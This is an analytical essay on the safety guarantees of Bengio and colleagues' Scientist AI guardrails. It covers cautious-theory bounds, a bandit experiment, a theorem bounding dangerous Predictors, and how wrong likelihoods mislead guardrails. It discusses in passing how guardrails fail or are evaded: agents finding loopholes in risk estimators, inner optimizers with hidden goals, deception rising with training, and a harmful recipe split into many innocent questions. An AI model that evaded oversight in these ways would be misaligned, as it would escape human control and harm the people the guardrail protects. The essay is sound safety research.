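The second rule drops the assumption of independent draws, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is separate from the threshold in the 2026 guardrail.) The guardrail then uses the highest forecast of harm among the kept theories. In the example, B's share is 0.3 out of 0.9, or 33 per cent, and C's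 is 0.1 out of 1, or 10 per cent. With α = 0.2, the rule keeps A and B and gives a harm forecast of 10 per cent. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C and the forecast rises to 20 per cent.

Proposition 4.5 guarantees that if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the forecast is never too low for any action. This holds because, when the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior does not rise on average. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse posterior to a share price that never rises in expectation. If the price had a good chance of growing tenfold, buyers could make money on average by waiting for it to do so.

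Choosing α is difficult because nobody knows the prior of the true theory. Under the 2025 design's prior, a true theory 30 bits long has a prior probability of about one in a billion. A 99 per cent guarantee then requires α to be below about one in a hundred billion. With α that small, the guardrail must consider almost every theory that the data haven't refuted, and some of those will predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

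The assumption that the true theory has some prior weight is also essential. The paper shows this with a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the posterior never settles and comes close to certainty in one theory and then in the other, infinitely often.

More data can't separate two theories that predict the same observations. For example, one theory might count harm whenever it happens, and another only when someone records it. The two agree as long as the recording works. An average over the theories could give the wrong one most of the weight. The second rule, with a small enough α, will very probably keep both. If the true theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering.

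### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machine arms. The agent could see a string of ten binary digits for each of the ten arms. An arm's average reward was the number of positions in which both its string and a hidden ten-digit binary string had a 1, and each payout varied randomly around that average with a variance of one. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible hidden strings as equally likely and updated after every reward.

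If a reward was above a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms that gave the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. The researchers chose this to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each guardrail.

The experiment compared four guardrails. Two used the cautious rules, one used the average forecast, and one used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have. Each guardrail blocked an action if its estimate of the chance of an explosion was above a threshold.

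- The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 0.1. If every action had a 10 per cent chance of exploding, about 93 per cent of full-length episodes would end in an explosion.
- The averaging guardrail had no explosions at low thresholds and frequent ones at higher thresholds. It generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- The second cautious rule depended heavily on α. Near 0 it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. Near 1 it blocked few actions and the agent exploded often. In between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
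- The first cautious rule was about as restrictive as the second with a low α, although the experiment violated its assumptions.

The result for the cheating guardrail shows that a per-action threshold can be too loose even when every estimate is perfect. For the second rule, the true string had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90 per cent guarantee required α to be below about 0.0001, and the guardrail was close to useless at very low values. At larger values, the forecast was high enough much more often than the proposition guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions, which matter least to a guardrail. For actions with a true 50 per cent chance of exploding, a large α usually led to a forecast that was too low.

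None of these results uses a premise about goals. They require the true theory to have prior weight, and they require the exact posterior, which is easy to calculate for 1,024 theories. A Scientist AI would have to approximate the posterior with a neural network. The bounds relate the exact posterior to the world, so they don't cover the network's approximation error. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of this error as another open problem, including the possibility that the agent has learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

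### Safety in the limit

Appendix A of the 2026 paper deals with the gap between the network and the posterior. It measures the risk of a guarded Predictor over its whole deployment as a_H(Q), the rise in the log-odds of H when the scaffold deploys Q with its guardrail, compared with a system that never answers. The calculation uses probabilities from the ideal posterior Pₙ. The designers set A_safe, the largest acceptable rise.

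The argument has two premises. The first is that the convergence in the accuracy case extends to the guardrail, so that the guarded answers of the Predictor Qₜ approach those of a guarded Pₙ. The second is guardrail adequacy: a system that used Pₙ itself, with the guardrail, would stay within the limit. It follows that

lim a_H(Qₜ) = a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe

where the limit is over training time t.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) rely on the same idea when they argue that a Scientist AI becomes safer as more computing power brings it closer to its training target. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception with more training. The argument holds only if the training target is safe, which guardrail adequacy requires.

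Bengio and colleagues point out that the guardrail rule doesn't guarantee adequacy, because many small risks can add up to a large one. With a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail allows an answer that raises the log-odds of harm by slightly less than 0.01. If the scaffold releases 1,000 such answers and the rises add up, the log-odds rise by almost 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a risk of one in a million into one of about 2 per cent. A user could exploit this by splitting a recipe for a toxin into 1,000 innocent questions. Showing the guardrail the earlier questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because it compares releasing each answer only with withholding that answer, and the earlier answers have already raised the baseline.

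Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget and dividing it among the releases. For example, if the total may at most double the odds, each of 1,000 answers could raise the log-odds by no more than about 0.0007. For this to work, designers would have to prove, for each deployment, how the individual rises relate to the total. The Predictor would also have to estimate tiny changes in risk reliably.

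Adequacy has another weakness, which a risk budget can't fix. Since Pₙ supplies the probabilities, a danger that the posterior doesn't recognise adds nothing to a_H. If nothing in the data suggested that a new compound was poisonous, the system could satisfy both premises and still help poison people. The 2024 bounds address this kind of error, but they apply to guardrails that use a cautious theory, whereas the 2026 guardrail uses the averaged probability.

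The limit result does not depend on the non-agency claim, because a hidden goal cannot change the predictions of a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly. For Predictors that do not match it exactly, LawZero relies on its main theorem, which adds assumptions about how training selects among imperfect Predictors.

### The arguments compared

| Argument | Claim it needs | What remains if that claim fails |
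|---|---|---|
| The Predictor has no drive to preserve itself or gain power | Non-agency | Limits on what it can do: it returns only numbers and keeps no memory between queries |
| It has no motive to deceive or flatter | Non-agency | Checks of its answers against known outcomes and against its own explanations |
| It has no motive to side with the agent it checks | Non-agency | A second, independent check, and a limit on how often an agent can resubmit a plan |
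| The estimator can safely evaluate an untrusted generator | Accuracy | Human review of the generator's arguments |
| The harm filter stops dangerous plans and misuse | Accuracy | Restricted access and rules about which questions users may ask |
| The guardrail withholds answers that raise the risk of harm | Accuracy | Withholding by default, or referring cases to a person |
| A cautious theory's forecast is at least as high as the true risk (2024 bounds) | Accuracy, including a true theory with prior weight and a correctly computed posterior | A cautious rule of thumb with no guarantee |
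| The guarded system is safe in the limit (Appendix A) | Accuracy, plus guardrail adequacy | If the network has not converged, the main 2026 theorem, which also needs the posterior to be adequate for its guarantee to mean much |

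## The 2026 theorem on dangerous Predictors

Theorem 5.26 is the main safety result in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues. It covers the imperfect Predictors that the limit result leaves out, and it bounds the probability that the Predictor is dangerous at any given step of training. A Predictor is dangerous with respect to a harm H if its guarded deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than the limit A_safe.

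The theorem is based on the idea that a difficult harm, like a win at Go, is very unlikely to happen by accident. In his 2025 talk, Bengio assumed that only about one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent and that a player makes about 100 moves. Someone moving at random would then win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He argued that Predictors that slant their answers to gain power are similarly rare among all possible Predictors. Training that never rewards the slant is therefore very unlikely to produce such a Predictor.

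The 2026 paper applies this to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. The Predictor can cause such a harm only by making many false negatives that fit together, or a few very large errors. The theorem holds formally for any H, but the rarity argument does not cover a harm that needs only one released recipe.

### Bands of equal loss

Bengio and colleagues compare Predictors that have about the same training loss, J, which measures disagreement with the ideal posterior. Comparing a trained Predictor with a typical random one would prove little, since most networks with random weights are too useless to be harmful. They divide the range of losses into narrow bands of equal width and define two quantities.

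Before training, some share of the networks with random initial weights whose loss falls in a given band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest such share in any band.

C_bad describes what training does to that share. Requirement 5.23 states that, at every step and in every band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad times what it was at initialization. It also assumes that training never produces a kind of Predictor that had no chance at all of appearing at initialization. The theorem is then

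P(the Predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose there are three bands and C_bad is 10.

| Band | Dangerous share at initialization | Highest share that training allows | Chance that the Predictor is in this band at step t |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 0.1 |
| Medium loss | 3 in a million | 30 in a million | 0.3 |
| Low loss | 2 in a million | 20 in a million | 0.6 |

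Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives at most 22 in a million. This is a weighted average of 10, 30 and 20, so it can't be higher than 30 in a million, which is C_bad × R_shell. The general proof does the same thing with any number of bands. Writing ν_t for probabilities at step t, A for the set of dangerous Predictors and B for a band,

ν_t(A) = Σ ν_t(A | B) ν_t(B) ≤ C_bad R_shell Σ ν_t(B) = C_bad R_shell

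because the probabilities of the bands add up to one.

The proof is correct, and Bengio and colleagues say that it is just algebra once Requirement 5.23 is granted. The theorem is informative only when C_bad is well below 1/R_shell, but the requirement is met by any finite C_bad. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is a million, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies.

LawZero describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, but says this is not an absolute guarantee. The result depends almost entirely on those conditions. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Tightening the safety standard doesn't help with this, because a lower A_safe makes more Predictors count as dangerous and may raise R_shell.

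LawZero also presents the result as showing that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. The theorem doesn't show this by itself, because its bound is the same at the first step of training as at the last. Any link between lower loss and lower danger has to come from the arguments about particular bands.

### A bound on outcomes, not on goals

Whether a Predictor is dangerous depends on what happens when people deploy it, not on why it gives its answers. A Predictor that slants its forecasts so that more people take up chess has a goal, but it isn't dangerous if H is a mass poisoning. The underconfident Predictor halves every rise in the log-odds of harm. It is dangerous if this causes the guardrail to let enough harm through, even though it has no goal.

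Bengio and colleagues write that the argument applies whether the bad answers come from an inner optimizer, an ordinary approximation error or a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategist. This intended generality makes the theorem more useful for safety, but it also means that the theorem can't establish the non-agency claim. Its conclusion, that the guardrail probably won't miss harm in the pattern that H requires, is closer to the accuracy claim.

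The absence of goals is a reason to expect a small C_bad. If training never rewards a Predictor for its effects, nothing in the training signal favours the dangerous ones. Consequence-invariance doesn't appear in the proof. Anyone who accepts Requirement 5.23 would have to accept the theorem, even if they reject consequence-invariance, and it's possible to accept consequence-invariance but reject the requirement.

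The formal symmetry by itself gives only a weak bound. In the random-walk example, Predictors that steer the marker to 5 and to −5 are equally likely, so neither kind can have a probability above one half. On a ring with twelve places, the limit for any one place is one in twelve. A much smaller limit would require a huge number of equally likely counterparts to the harm, which real harms may not have.

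Symmetry does not prevent the underconfident Predictor, which is itself consequence-invariant. Training could make underconfidence more common without favouring any future over another. Bengio and colleagues allow for this possibility when they say that dangerous Predictors might become more common through ordinary features such as capability, coherence or fit to the data, but they argue that any such link would be accidental.

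### Ten thousand errors or one

The paper's main illustration of rarity is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe psychological harm to a number of users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the guardrail would have to approve each step. Bengio and colleagues suppose that there are 100 users and 100 safety-critical turns with each, which makes 10,000 false negatives. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

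0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

They add that the 1 per cent is only illustrative, that the theorem does not assume independence, and that R_shell is the actual share of Predictors with the whole pattern. The caveat about independence matters more than the calculation, because one network, with one set of weights, gives all 10,000 answers, and the questions are very similar. If 1 per cent of Predictors treat a warm tone as a sign that a reply is harmless, and this alone makes them approve every harmful turn, then R_shell is at least 0.01.

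| What produces the 10,000 false negatives | Share of Predictors that make them all |
|---|---|
| 10,000 independent errors, each with probability 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ |
| Ten independent faults, each with probability 0.01 and each causing 1,000 of the errors | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One fault with probability 0.01 that causes them all | 0.01 |

With one shared fault, the theorem gives no guarantee once C_bad reaches 100. Making the fault much rarer doesn't restore the original figure, because even a fault found in one Predictor in a billion would be 10¹⁹⁹⁹¹ times as common as 10,000 independent errors occurring together.

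The comparison with Go is misleading for the same reason. A Go player has to find a different good move in each position, but a guardrail can fail 10,000 times by repeating the same mistake of not detecting danger.

Ignorance alone can have this effect. A new network whose outputs are all close to 0.5 detects no rise in the log-odds of harm, so the 2026 guardrail lets everything through. If the chatbot's guardrail used this rule, almost every network at initialization would make all 10,000 errors. R_shell is the largest share in any band, so the early networks could bring it close to 1 even if low-loss networks were much safer.

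Bengio and colleagues suggest that outputs near 0.5 at initialization make dangerous false negatives less likely, because the network's outputs would have to fall a long way to give a harm a low probability. This is right for a guardrail that blocks actions above a fixed probability of harm, but not for one that checks only whether that probability rises. Developers could avoid the problem by applying the theorem only to bands whose Predictors they might deploy, but they would need a reason to think those Predictors had learned how released answers lead to H.

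A hidden goal is also a shared cause. If a network contained an inner optimizer whose goal was for the chatbot to succeed, that one mechanism would produce all the false negatives. The risk would then depend on how often such a mechanism arises, which can't be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of its separate effects. Bengio and colleagues reply that the optimizer would either appear in the Explainer's account of the reasoning or have to maintain a consistent pattern of errors, which training penalises. The size of that penalty depends on how much weight training gives to the questions concerned.

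They give a similar answer about a Predictor that misunderstands "harm" in a way that happens to favour H, which is that training rewards consistency between paraphrases and translations. This should catch a Predictor that calls the same reply harmful in English and harmless in French. It is less likely to catch one that consistently believes warm replies are harmless, because that belief is coherent, although wrong.

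### The finer bound

Appendix B replaces the two numbers with a separate bound for each band:

P(dangerous at step t | band B) ≤ exp(K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B)

The first three terms raise the bound, and the last one lowers it.

| Term | Name in the paper | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K_B(t) | Residual feature localization | How much training can concentrate on dangerous Predictors through things the optimizer responds to, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss |
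| K_B^μ | Initialization distortion | How much more often random initial weights give a dangerous Predictor than an even spread over the band would |
| log N_H(B) | Harm-pattern multiplicity | How many different patterns of error would bring about the harm |
| d_B Ψ_B | Within-band sparsity | How rare any one of these patterns is under an even spread over the band |

The derivation starts from an even spread over the band, which gives each pattern a probability of at most exp(−d_B Ψ_B). Summing over the patterns multiplies this bound by N_H(B). Random weights and training can then raise the total by factors of at most exp(K_B^μ) and exp(K_B(t)), respectively. This calculation stays within one band, whereas the main theorem combines the worst starting share from one band with the worst effect of training from another.

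In the sparsity term, d_B is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer. m_H is the number of independent errors that the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) and log N_H(B) to grow at most in proportion to m_H. They expect d_B to be far larger than m_H, so they think the sparsity term will dominate.

They work out the simplest case, in which all directions of error are equally likely. Suppose a Predictor answers 10,000 questions, 100 of which are the guardrail's questions about H. On average, 1 per cent of its total squared error falls on those 100. Suppose also that it is dangerous only if at least 5 per cent does, which makes its squared error per guardrail question at least five times the average. By their formula, the share of Predictors that are dangerous is then below 10⁻⁸⁹.

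Adding questions does not improve this figure, however. The loss is an average over questions, so a Predictor with 100,000 questions and the same loss has ten times as much total error. Errors of the same size on the 100 guardrail questions now make up only 0.5 per cent of that total, whereas 100 average questions would make up 0.1 per cent. The formula puts the figure below 10⁻⁸⁸, very close to the earlier value. The rarity comes almost entirely from the 100 errors that the harm requires and how large they have to be.

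This weakens the argument that d_B will overwhelm the other terms. The sparsity term in the example is about 206, roughly twice m_H, and the terms it has to outweigh may also be proportional to m_H. If training made dangerous Predictors more common by a factor of about eight for each of the 100 guardrail questions, that increase would cancel the whole sparsity term. Lower loss would help the argument, because the same guardrail errors would then stand out more from the average.

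The assumption that all directions are equally likely is also doubtful, as Bengio and colleagues note in a remark on flat directions of the loss. Changing a Predictor along a flat direction barely changes its loss, so a band contains very many Predictors that differ in that way. If the errors that allow H lie along flat directions, dangerous Predictors may be common, and the sparsity term can collapse. If the loss instead penalises those errors heavily, the simple calculation may understate how rare dangerous Predictors are.

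Suppose training gives each of the 100 guardrail questions a hundredth of the weight of any other question. Errors on them then add very little to the training loss. A typical Predictor in the band would have about half of its squared error on those 100 questions, far above the 5 per cent that makes it dangerous.

Requirement 5.17 is meant to prevent this by obliging developers to give safety questions as a group at least a set share of the weight in training. That is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that every kind of safety question gets enough weight. A training set could have plenty of questions about poisons and very few about slow psychological influence.

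### Training does not sample evenly

The strongest published evidence against relying on rarity comes from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an online post in a debate about a different conclusion. The post criticizes arguments that infer what training will produce from how many networks of each kind are possible. It points out that the same reasoning predicts that almost every trained network should overfit, meaning that it fits its training data but does badly on new data, whereas networks usually generalize. Wider networks can represent more of the functions that fail on new data, yet they generalize at least as well as narrow ones, and usually better. The post concludes that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, is nothing like drawing at random from the functions that fit the training data.

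The objection applies equally to counting arguments for safety. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the functions that fit some training set also works on new data, and training nearly always finds one that does, initialization and training together have made such functions about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more common than they are among all the functions that fit. Factors this large are normal in machine learning.

The 2026 theorem allows for these factors, because C_bad, K_B(t) and K_B^μ all measure departures from even sampling. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that training picks Predictors at random, but they need the departures to be small for dangerous Predictors. They expect this because training has no signal favouring such Predictors. But ordinary training also has no signal favouring functions that work on new data, since it measures only fit to the old data. The usual explanation for why it finds them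 anyway is that initialization and training favour simple functions, which tend to generalize.

A preference for simplicity would make 10,000 unrelated errors less likely, because a network would need a lot of structure to produce them. It would do much less to prevent a simple shared fault, and might even encourage one. For example, "Warm replies are harmless" is a simpler rule than the truth about psychological influence, and it may fit most of the records. The case for a small C_bad is therefore much stronger when the harm requires many coordinated errors than when it requires only a crude misconception. A hidden goal could be either kind of case, depending on how simple a mechanism it needs.

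Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding controlled noise to training might help by breaking up accidental concentrations of dangerous Predictors. They leave the noise's effect on C_bad to future work.

### Harm measured by the posterior

Like the limit result, the theorem measures danger with the ideal posterior, so it can't detect a mistake in the posterior itself.

Suppose that a certain style of reply causes a breakdown in one in 100 vulnerable users, but the ideal posterior, based on sparse records, puts the risk at one in 10,000. A Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will give the risk as one in 10,000, and the guardrail will let the replies through. Users will have breakdowns 100 times as often as predicted. But a calculation of the Predictor's danger also uses the one-in-10,000 figure, so the Predictor can count as safe. The theorem may well hold here, with a tiny bound,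 because it covers only departures from the posterior.

The proof doesn't depend on what "dangerous" means. It would work just as well for Predictors that give a particular question an answer above one half. It would also work if danger were defined by what really happens, but then the bound could be empty. If the posterior missed the risk, every Predictor close enough to the posterior would miss it too, so nearly all the Predictors in the lowest-loss bands would be dangerous and R_shell would be close to 1.

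R_shell can also be large under the original definition. If the guarded posterior exceeds A_safe, for example because many small permitted risks add up, Predictors very close to it will generally exceed the limit too. The theorem doesn't explicitly assume an adequate guardrail, but R_shell is unlikely to be small without one.

A target built from a learned likelihood adds another source of shared faults, because one error in the likelihood can affect thousands of answers.

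### How to test the assumptions

Remark 5.29 in the 2026 paper proposes a way to falsify the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would create many networks with random initial weights, carry out many independent training runs, and record the losses. They would then search for dangerous Predictors in narrow bands of loss, especially those where training tends to end. If they found many in one band, the claim would be false.

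Finding no dangerous Predictors would prove much less, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If 1,000 independent runs produced none, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 0.3 per cent. They would need about three million clean runs to lower that bound to one in a million. An optimizer that searches for dangerous Predictors can find one even if they are extremely rare, so finding one this way shows that they exist but not that they are common.

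The low-loss bands are the ones that matter, but they are especially hard to study because random weights almost never give a network with a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. They also suggest stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of training with added noise that can explore networks of similar loss.

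For K_B(t), they propose comparing Predictors with similar losses and checking whether gradients, curvature or the state of the optimizer predict which ones are dangerous. If so, training could concentrate on the dangerous ones by accident. The researchers would need a stand-in for danger, because nobody can compute the ideal posterior for a realistic system. They wouldn't need one in a small artificial world where the exact posterior is available, such as the bandit with 1,024 hidden strings.

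A small world would also allow a direct test of independence. Researchers could train 1,000 Predictors and choose ten guardrail questions, each of which 1 per cent of the Predictors get dangerously wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of a given Predictor failing on all ten questions would be 10⁻²⁰. If a single fault caused all the errors, about ten of the 1,000 Predictors would fail on all ten. Even one such Predictor would therefore be overwhelming evidence of a shared cause.

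Detailed published criticism of the theorem is hard to find. *AI Safety* (September 2026) discusses Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety architecture. It describes the Predictor as a supervisory model that could, for instance, forecast the consequences of a software patch that an agent proposes to install. It calls Scientist AI complementary to assurance for the whole system, and proposes connecting its forecasts with independent verification and operational controls. Independent verification is a sensible precaution, provided that the verifier doesn't share the Predictor's faults. A second Predictor trained on the same records towards the same posterior could easily make the same 10,000 errors.

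## What a wrong likelihood does to the answers

A wrong likelihood can lead a guardrail to approve a dangerous action even if every other part of the system works perfectly. Suppose an AI agent proposes adding a new compound to animal feed, and the guardrail blocks any action with a 1 per cent or higher chance of harm. The compound is either safe or toxic, and both are equally probable at the start. If it is toxic, using it will certainly cause harm. Five laboratories test it independently, and none finds an adverse effect. The probability of each clean report is 0.9 if the compound is safe and 0.6 if it is toxic, because short tests miss many adverse effects.

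### Five clean reports

Each clean report multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Five clean reports lower the odds from 1 to (2/3)⁵ = 0.13, a probability of 0.12, so the guardrail blocks the action. Suppose instead that the system takes its likelihoods from a trained model that gives 0.3 in place of 0.6. Each clean report cuts the odds to a third. After five reports the odds are 1/243 and the probability of toxicity is 0.004, so the guardrail allows the action.

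| Clean reports | Probability of toxicity, correct likelihood | Probability of toxicity, learned likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.00002 |

After one report, the error doesn't change the decision, because both figures are far above the threshold. But each further report halves the learned odds again relative to the correct ones, so they are 32 times too low after five reports and 1,024 times too low after ten. With the correct likelihood, the guardrail would approve the compound only after 12 clean reports.

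An error in the other direction is much less dangerous. If the trained model used 0.8 instead of 0.6, the probability of toxicity after five reports would be 0.36, and the guardrail would still block the compound. Such errors make the system less useful by blocking safe compounds.

The 2026 guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without a release, but this does not remove the error. Suppose the animals already face a 0.1 per cent risk of the same illness from other causes. Using the compound raises the log-odds of illness by 4.9 under the correct likelihood, but by only 1.6 under the learned one. A guardrail with a threshold of 2 would therefore make the same mistake.

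Training would not reveal the problem either. Bengio and colleagues expect approximation errors to appear as a higher training loss or as greater uncertainty, but a network that returns 0.004 matches its target exactly, so its loss is zero.

The definition of epistemic caution counts 0.004 as a failure if ρ is 0.02, because the ideal posterior is 0.12. But developers can apply the definition only if they know the ideal posterior. If they have only the learned likelihood, they will compare 0.004 with 0.004 and find nothing wrong.

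### More data can make the error permanent

The five reports were all clean, but if the compound is toxic, about 40 per cent of later reports should find an adverse effect. The learned likelihood gives an adverse report a probability of 0.7 if the compound is toxic and 0.1 if it is safe, so each adverse report multiplies the odds of toxicity by seven. After 60 clean reports and 40 adverse ones, the odds of toxicity are about 150,000 to 1, so in this case more data corrects the mistake.

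A slightly larger error produces the wrong answer. Suppose the trained model uses 0.2 instead of 0.6. A clean report then divides the odds of toxicity by 4.5, and an adverse report multiplies them by eight. After the same 100 reports, the odds are about 1,200 to 1 that the compound is safe, although it is toxic, and each further batch of reports on it will, on average, raise those odds.

The reason is that Bayesian updating favours the theory that comes closest to the data, and a wrong likelihood changes which theory that is. Statisticians measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the log of the true probability of an observation exceeds the log of the probability a theory gives it. It is zero for a perfect theory. For a toxic compound, 60 per cent of whose reports are clean, the distances are:

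| Theory | Probability it gives to a clean report | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, correct likelihood | 0.6 | 0 |
| Toxic, learned likelihood | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Toxic, worse learned likelihood | 0.2 | 0.38 |

At 0.3 the true theory is still closer to the data than its rival. Below about 0.23 it is further away, so at 0.2 the posterior settles on "safe".

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that if the class of theories is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't contain the true distribution, then under certain conditions the posterior concentrates near the theories with the smallest divergence from that distribution. The posterior can also narrow as data accumulate, so the system grows more confident while staying wrong. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave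 posteriors*, proves new versions, for both correct and wrong models, of a classical theorem about how the posterior takes the shape of a bell curve.

The same analysis applies when the likelihood comes from a trained network. *Metropolis-Hastings via Classification* (2021) takes the likelihood from a classifier, treats the resulting posterior as that of a misspecified model, and gives conditions under which it concentrates around that model's best approximation to the truth.

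The argument that Scientist AI is accurate relies on a language rich enough to express a correct theory. But a richer language doesn't correct the probabilities the trained model assigns to statements in that language. The model can assign the wrong probabilities to "the compound is toxic" even when the statement is true and perfectly expressed.

### When the posterior misses even the closest theory

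The posterior may not settle on the closest theory. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which it fails to do so even though the prior puts some weight near that theory, which is the usual assumption in results of this kind. A review, *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), describes simulations in which the posterior settled on a blend of theories that fitted the data better than any single one.

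Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show how much damage a wrong likelihood can do in an ordinary regression. In their data, the outcome depended on four predictors plus random noise. The system was not given the number of relevant predictors, so it averaged over models with 0 to 50 predictors. All the models assumed the same noise level for every data point.

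In one version of the experiment, this assumption was correct. In the other, the researchers used a coin toss to replace about half of the data points with a point at which all the predictors and the outcome were exactly zero. These points lie exactly on the line that the system is supposed to find, so they have no noise. The researchers doubled the noise variance of the remaining points to keep the overall noise level the same. The likelihood was therefore wrong, although the class still included a model with the right four predictors and the best possible forecasts.

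Standard Bayesian averaging did very well with the correct likelihood, but with the wrong one it moved its weight to models with far too many predictors and made poor forecasts. It was also overconfident, as its squared errors were larger than it predicted. It eventually recovered, but it needed much more data to do so when the researchers allowed up to 100 predictors instead of 50. Allowing the extra predictors had made no difference when the likelihood was correct.

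That last result is a concern for a Scientist AI because its class of theories is meant to be as broad as possible. In this experiment, a broad class did harm only when the likelihood was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they deliberately chose data that would cause problems, and say that researchers still need to study how often real data cause them.

They trace the failure to averaging. A blend of bad models can predict the next data point well by the logarithmic score, even when every model in it is far from the truth. They write that standard Bayesian inference is fine for anyone who cares only about that score. The failure shows up in other tasks, such as keeping squared errors small or judging one's own reliability. Estimating the probability of a rare harm is also a different task from predicting the next record, so a system could do well on its training records and still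 be a poor guardrail.

Their remedy is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. SafeBayes chooses η by going through the data in order. For each candidate value, it adds up the expected loss from predicting each next point with a theory drawn at random from the current posterior, and it picks the value with the smallest total. In a related example with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4. When the likelihood was wrong, SafeBayes did far better than standard averaging. It needed about twice as much data as when the likelihood was correct, which is reasonable given that half of the points carried little information. When the likelihood was correct, it did only slightly worse than standard averaging.

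In the compound example, a learning rate of 0.4 would make the odds of toxicity after five clean reports (1/3)² = 1/9. The probability of toxicity would then be 0.10, close to the correct 0.12. However, SafeBayes would choose a learning rate of 1. All five reports are clean, the theory that the compound is safe predicts clean reports best, and a rate of 1 moves the posterior towards that theory fastest. SafeBayes can detect the error only when adverse reports arrive.

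The discount also weakens evidence of danger. If the first report finds an adverse effect, the probability of toxicity should be 0.80. The learned likelihood gives 0.88, and a learning rate of 0.4 would lower that to 0.69. If evidence of danger lowers the estimated probability of danger under the learned likelihood, no learning rate can correct the error, because the lowest setting only restores the prior.

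### Language models as a source of likelihoods

A language model is an obvious source for the likelihoods of everyday evidence, because it can respond to almost any theory and report. Developers could give it the theory that a compound is toxic, then either read off the probability it assigns to the text of a clean report or ask it how likely such a report would be, as a percentage.

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes that the probability of a text depends heavily on its length. The exact wording of a two-page report is far less probable than that of a one-line summary of the same result. Much of this effect should cancel when the model scores the same text under two theories, since only the ratio matters. It remains a problem whenever the system compares different descriptions of an event.

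Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether such probabilities fit together. In one example, the two theories are that the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare and that it is Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark about preferring social observers. In separate runs, the researchers measured the model's prior for each author, the probability of the remark given each author, and the probability of each author given the remark. They then compared how far the remark moved the model's odds with how far it should have moved them under Bayes' rule.

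Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the two rose with model size, from about 0.48 for the smallest model to 0.74 for the best. Every model updated less than its own likelihoods implied, and in the ten models the paper tabulates, the shift was typically 30 to 48 per cent of the expected size. Even the best model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. The test doesn't show whether the updates were too small or the likelihoods too extreme. The difference matters for a guardrail, because a Predictor trained on extreme likelihoods would be overconfident. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text, so today's best systems may do much better.

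Bayesian learning also requires that a forecaster be unable to predict which way its own forecast will move. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Falck and colleagues in which language models violated this condition on simple synthetic data.

Asking for a percentage brings different problems. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They asked how likely each was to be the doctor, before and after revealing that one had recently performed surgery. They also asked what percentage of nurses perform surgery, and the models answered exactly zero in 99 to 100 per cent of trials.

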